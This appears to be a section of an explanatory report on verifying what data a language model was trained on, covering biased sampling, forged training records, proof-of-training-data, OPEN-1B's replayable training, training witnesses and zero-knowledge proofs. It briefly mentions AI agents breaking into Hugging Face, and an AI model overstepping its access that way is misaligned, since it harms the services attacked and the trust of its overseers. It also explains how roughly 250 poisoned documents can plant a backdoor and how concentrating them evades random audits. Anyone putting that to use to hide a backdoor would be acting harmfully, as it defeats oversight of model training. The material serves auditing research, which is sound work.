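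Auditors often get less access than any of this research assumes. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the main model involved.

### A sample that the developer chose

A developer that won't open its whole corpus might offer a sample. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied a similar situation, in which an organisation publishes some of its decisions to show that it treats people fairly. They built an algorithm that picks a fair-looking subset of the real data, and found in theory and in experiments that the deception is hard to detect.

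For example, suppose a lender has decided on 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and approved 300 of the men and 200 of the women. It publishes 400 of these real decisions, with 100 approvals and 100 rejections for each sex. As in the full set, half the applicants are women and half the applications were approved, so a person who checks those totals finds nothing wrong. But the sample shows equal approval rates for men and women, while the real rates are 60% for men and 40% for women.

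A developer could use the same trick with a training corpus, though Fukuchi and colleagues did not test this. The developer could choose political articles that were balanced overall and matched the corpus in length, date and source, even if the corpus leaned heavily to one side. As with the pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, each article would look fine on its own.

The auditor can address this by choosing the sample at random. If 2% of a corpus consists of some kind of document, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 such documents, and the chance of getting none is about two in a billion. A random sample of the finished corpus can't reveal what the developer deleted, so the auditor would also need a sample from before filtering. To confirm that either sample comes from the data used to make the model, the auditor would need the developer's cooperation and records of the training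 run.

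## From proof-of-training-data to OPEN-1B: checking a declared dataset

An auditor who has a developer's full dataset still needs to know whether the developer trained on it. The developer may have added documents, skipped some, or assembled a more presentable dataset after finishing the model. Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, and with ordinary software the weights would come out slightly different even if the developer had been honest. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run in pieces. The most exact result so far is OPEN-1B, a small language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining and compare the result with the original bit for bit.

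### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposes an early scheme in which developers save checkpoints during training and compute hashes of the data, the settings and the checkpoints. A hash changes unpredictably if even one bit of its input changes. The developer combines all the hashes into one and signs it. If the developer later swaps the data, the recomputed hash will no longer match the signed one.

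The auditor picks some of the stretches between checkpoints at random and repeats the training for those. If there are $m$ stretches, the developer falsified $a$ of them, and the auditor checks $v$, the chance of missing every false one is about

$$p \approx e^{-av/m}$$

With 2,500 stretches, 5 of them false, and 50 checks, the developer gets away with it about 90% of the time.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced a related idea, proof-of-learning, in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Only the real owner should have a convincing series of checkpoints leading from random weights to the finished ones, because forging such a series should take at least as much work as training the model.

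Other researchers soon found ways to forge training records with less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reviews these methods. A forger can start from weights that look random but are already close to the finished model. A forger can also design training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, or get a similar effect by reordering real examples. In small networks, forged records could support false claims about what the training set contained. A developer who had trained on forbidden text could use such a forgery to appear to have trained on a clean dataset.

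### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier that a declared dataset produced a given set of weights. A forgery should fail even if the forger uses far more compute than honest training takes, whereas proof-of-learning only required forgery to take more compute than honest training. They don't claim to have reached this goal with mathematical certainty, and describe their tests as a first proposal.

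The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

The most reliable test is to retrain a segment. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, $W_{i-1}$, trains on the declared data, and compares the result, $\hat{W}_i$, with the checkpoint the developer reported, $W_i$:

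$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment. If the weights travelled 10 units on average and the two results are 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. The verifier has to allow some error because different hardware gives slightly different results.

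To block the known forgeries, the protocol takes the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. Both come from a random seed, $s$, which the developer must compute from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{rand}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ means joining the hashes end to end, and $s_{rand}$ is a short random number that lets the developer train on the same data more than once. Changing one letter of one example gives a new seed, and so new starting weights and a new data order, which the old checkpoints no longer match. The developer also can't design an example to shift the weights at a particular point in training, because adding it changes when every example appears.

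### Catching a model just after it has read something

Retraining is too expensive to do everywhere, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheap test that works on every segment. They found that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and then gradually loses most of that advantage. They measure the advantage as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\left[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\right] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

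$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the model with weights $W$, and $D_v$ is a set of texts that the developer held out of training. A positive value means that the model predicts $d$ better than it predicts a typical unseen text. The verifier then looks at how much this value changed during a segment:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

The change should usually be large for texts that the developer really used in segment $i$. If the developer made up the checkpoint, there is no such change. This test is much easier than testing for membership without the developer's help, because the verifier can compare the model just before and just after it was trained on the text.

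The same measurement limits how much declared data the developer could have skipped. Suppose the developer skipped a share $\kappa$ of a segment. The skipped texts should behave like unseen ones. The verifier chooses a low mark on the $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ scale and finds that a share $q$ of the unseen texts falls below it, along with a share $f$ of the declared texts. The skipped texts alone would put $\kappa q$ of the declared texts below the mark, so $f$ must be at least that large, and

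$$\kappa \le \frac{f}{q}$$

If 10% of unseen texts fall below the mark and only 2% of the declared ones do, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment. It may have skipped none, because some texts the model did train on also fall below the mark. If 8% of the declared texts fell below it, the limit would be 80%. That is too loose to prove anything, so the verifier would retrain the segment to check.

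Checking 1% of the texts in this way takes about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The verifier measures the loss on each sampled text about four times, and each measurement takes about a third of the computation of training on that text, so the total is $4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$. This excludes retraining, and repeating just one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add another 5.6%.

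### What the tests catch

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of cheating on their own GPT-2 training runs. The table lists what they observed and what retraining a suspicious segment should show.

| What the developer does | Memorisation | Distance between checkpoints | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The model shows no trace of the earlier segments | A large jump | Should expose it |
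| Invents checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The usual rise is missing | Nothing suspicious | Should expose it |
| Trains on undeclared data as well | Nothing unusual | A jump, if the additions are in a few segments | Exposes it |
| Skips declared data | The limit on skipped data rises | Can cancel out a jump from added data | Should expose it |

Undeclared additions are the hardest to find, because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorized texts the verifier has never seen. Retraining a few random segments should find some additions if the developer spreads them across the run, and the weights move unusually far in a segment where the developer puts many. But the researchers admit that a modest addition to a small number of segments would be missed, so the protocol can't detect most copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

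The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model writes the data during training, so nobody can fix it in advance. For example, the protocol wouldn't cover OpenAI's Nerdy reward. The verifier also sees the developer's data, weights and code, which few companies would accept. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

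### A few hundred documents

Even a small addition to the training data can matter. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger phrase appears. Models with 600 million weights and models with 13 billion needed about the same number of documents, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In their main test, the trigger only made the model write gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour may need more documents.

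At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would add about 0.05% to one segment of the GPT-2 run. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5%, a hundred times as much. The hardware noise that the verifier has to tolerate could easily hide the smaller change.

Random checks can also miss a backdoor. If the developer put all 250 documents into one of Berghoff's 2,500 stretches, an auditor who checked 50 stretches at random would miss them 98% of the time. To rule out a backdoor, a verifier needs to check nearly the whole run, using a comparison with no tolerance for error.

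### Why ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly

Publishing everything doesn't solve this problem. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained Ai2's smaller Olmo 3 model from scratch on Google's processors and matched the original on held-out tests. The match is good evidence that the published recipe works, but it can't rule out a few hundred undeclared documents in the original's training data, because a model with a backdoor may score just as well.

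The weights don't match exactly because computers round after almost every operation. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different processors split it differently, so their answers differ in the last digits. Each training step then builds on the differences from the previous step.

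*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) overcame this for three types of NVIDIA processor and models of up to 117 million weights. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights, and an auditor can replay its training on processors from different manufacturers.

### OPEN-1B

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn's software adds the numbers in every sum in the same order, whether it runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor, an Apple chip or an ordinary computer processor. The software also removes smaller differences between chips. For example, some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the software makes all of them do so.

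The order of the training data also had to stay the same regardless of the number of processors. Normally it depends on that number, because each processor loads its own share. For OPEN-1B, a single seed determines one long sequence of text, which the processors then divide up. A cluster of 48 processors and one home computer therefore go through the same text in the same order.

At every training step, the cluster computed a hash from the data, the weights, the gradients and the internal state of the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). To audit a step, someone downloads the data and a checkpoint, repeats the calculations of all 48 processors one after another, and compares the hashes. If Gensyn had trained on even one undeclared document in that step, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

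The model trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, far too many for one auditor to check. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on an eight-processor machine, one H100 processor would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about two and a half years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps. Gensyn published checkpoints only every 100 steps, so checking a step in between probably requires replaying some of the steps before it.

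Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many people have taken part or what share of the steps they have checked. The share matters because exact comparison can reveal undeclared data only in the steps that somebody checks. If volunteers had checked a random tenth of the steps, an undeclared document in a single step would have a 90% chance of going undetected. Anyone who relies on the shared audit also has to trust that the auditors did the work and are independent of the developer.

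### The price of exactness

On the six machines Gensyn used, its software ran about five times slower than PyTorch, the standard training software, even before computing the hashes. With a hash at every step, it was almost seven times slower. The run took 27.8 days of active training, and would have taken about four days at the speed measured for PyTorch.

To limit the extra computation, Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit whole numbers instead of the usual 16-bit format. This made the model somewhat worse at predicting text than a PyTorch version trained on the same data in the same order. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B after pretraining. But OLMo 2 1B had trained on ten times as many tokens, so the gap isn't mainly due to the exactness requirement.

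The slowdown might be much smaller if the verifier used the same hardware as the developer. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that making a 7-billion-weight model's training repeat exactly on the same kind of processor slows it by 1.6% to 8.2%. If that holds for larger runs, most of OPEN-1B's slowdown comes from letting people check it on whatever computer they own. Most volunteers couldn't buy the same processors as the developer, though a government agency could.

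Gensyn has a commercial interest in this technology. Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe another Gensyn product, which reruns a model's jobs exactly. A customer who pays someone else to run a model could, for example, use it to check the result. The audit also depends on Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library. Still, the central claim is unusually easy to test, because a single mismatched step would count against it.

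### Checking while the model trains

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept less certainty in exchange for speed. With their method, training takes at most 1.19 times as long, and they tested it on models with up to about 2 billion weights.

A small program runs beside the training software on the developer's machines. At every step it records fingerprints of the data, the optimiser's state and the weights, and chains them together so that nobody can change one record without invalidating the ones after it. It also picks about 1% of the steps at random and immediately runs them again to check whether the declared data produces the same result, so nobody has to store thousands of checkpoints or repeat the training later.

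The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute and hard to forge. The program multiplies each weight matrix, $\theta$, by a fixed, much narrower matrix, $Q$, and records a hash of the product $\theta Q$. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to only a few weights will almost certainly alter this product. A cheater could change many weights in a coordinated way that leaves $\theta Q$ the same, but in Liu and Sharma's tests, attempts to do this either failed or badly damaged the model.

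In their experiments, checking 1% of the steps detected harmful amounts of added, removed or substituted text almost every time. But the altered text was spread evenly across the run, which makes it easier to find. If a developer cheats in $k$ steps, the chance that the program repeats none of them is about $0.99^k$. For 250 planted documents, that chance is 8% if each is in a different step and 99% if they are all in the same step. A single step could hold all 250, since a typical batch for OPEN-1B has 1,152 sequences of text, but a backdoor planted in one step might fade during the rest of training.

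When the training data is open, outsiders can also use the record to show that a particular text was *not* used, which they can rarely establish from a finished model. The check compares fingerprints of exact text, so it would not detect a paraphrase.

The method also requires that the developer can't tamper with the recording program. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult, but they only assume that the program is secure. A developer who got around the disguise could sign a false record. An auditor who replays a step of OPEN-1B doesn't need that assumption, because the replay runs on the auditor's own computer.

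### When the data has to stay private

Gensyn could publish everything because it built OPEN-1B from public data, but xAI went to court to avoid disclosing much less. For companies like xAI, the most attractive tool would be a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret information behind it.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a system called ZkAudit uses such proofs. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. A commitment keeps its contents secret and prevents the developer from changing them. The developer then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Later, an auditor can ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer gives an answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could in principle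 learn how many pages came from a given website without reading any of them.

Proofs of training take a long time to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the published figures. ZkAudit needs 328 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, and another system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds for a network with 10.1 million. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would take more than two years, even for a network less than a hundredth of its size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, which needs far fewer steps.

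These proofs also normally use exact whole-number arithmetic, while graphics processors round. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that such a proof therefore covers an approximation of the training run, not the calculations the processors carried out. They propose a design that handles the rounding directly and saves time by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. An auditor's device would record the traffic between the developer's machines so that the developer couldn't invent a run.

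Their design could also let a developer prove, while keeping its training data secret, that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of that data, such as 0.1% for text about biological weapons. The California and EU summaries don't show this. But nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 problems to solve first and estimate that a working demonstration would take about three years. The first version would cover only the pretraining of fairly simple architectures, not reinforcement learning.

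### What zkLLMPoT proves

zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but Liang and colleagues get its short reported times by leaving out the training. Those times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on those texts and proves that its loss, or another score agreed beforehand, has the stated value. The time this takes doesn't depend on how long the model trained, because the proof covers a single pass through the finished model.

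This can support a claim about what a model can do. For example, Moonshot can't safely publish the version of Kimi it trained without hacking safeguards. With a method like this, it could commit to both versions and prove how well each predicts hacking texts that an auditor picks. The public would get evidence of the difference without getting the more dangerous weights.

But the proof wouldn't show that filtered data caused the difference, or which data either model had trained on. An auditor can ask for the loss on a particular book and treat a low value as a sign that the model trained on it. This is an ordinary membership test with the usual risk of a false accusation, except that the proof guarantees the developer reported the loss honestly.

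The times are also estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs, for passages of 512 tokens, and added up the results. They don't report the time for a complete proof of a real model.

### What the developer left out

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes verification of training as "hollow without credible claims about the data". Even a perfect proof that a dataset produced a model takes the developer's declared dataset as given. Berghoff made the same point in 2020 about his own scheme, which could prove that a developer had used certain data but would still require somebody to check whether the data was sound. Reading the data may not be enough, since the way somebody selected the examples can give even a correctly declared dataset a hidden effect.

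OPEN-1B's data came from four public collections that other groups had already filtered. From one of them, the educational web collection FineWeb-Edu, Gensyn kept only pages that scored at least 3 for educational value, about a quarter of the total. An auditor can confirm that the model trained on exactly the pages that remained. Outsiders can also find the discarded pages, but only because the original collection is public and Gensyn disclosed its filtering rule. If Gensyn had kept both secret, every training step would still match in the audit.

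A developer could therefore delete pages about a political dispute, or have a model rewrite the whole corpus, then honestly declare the data used in training and pass every test described here.

Starting the record earlier could close part of this gap, and Berghoff suggests extending the same protection to the collection and preparation of data. The developer would sign a hash of the raw collection before filtering it, and an auditor would run the declared filter on a random sample to see whether it removed the same pages. That would expose the missing pages, unless the developer had never collected them. It still wouldn't show why the developer chose the filter. If a filter blocks a list of websites, its code is the same whether the developer thought the sites were unreliable or disliked their politics.
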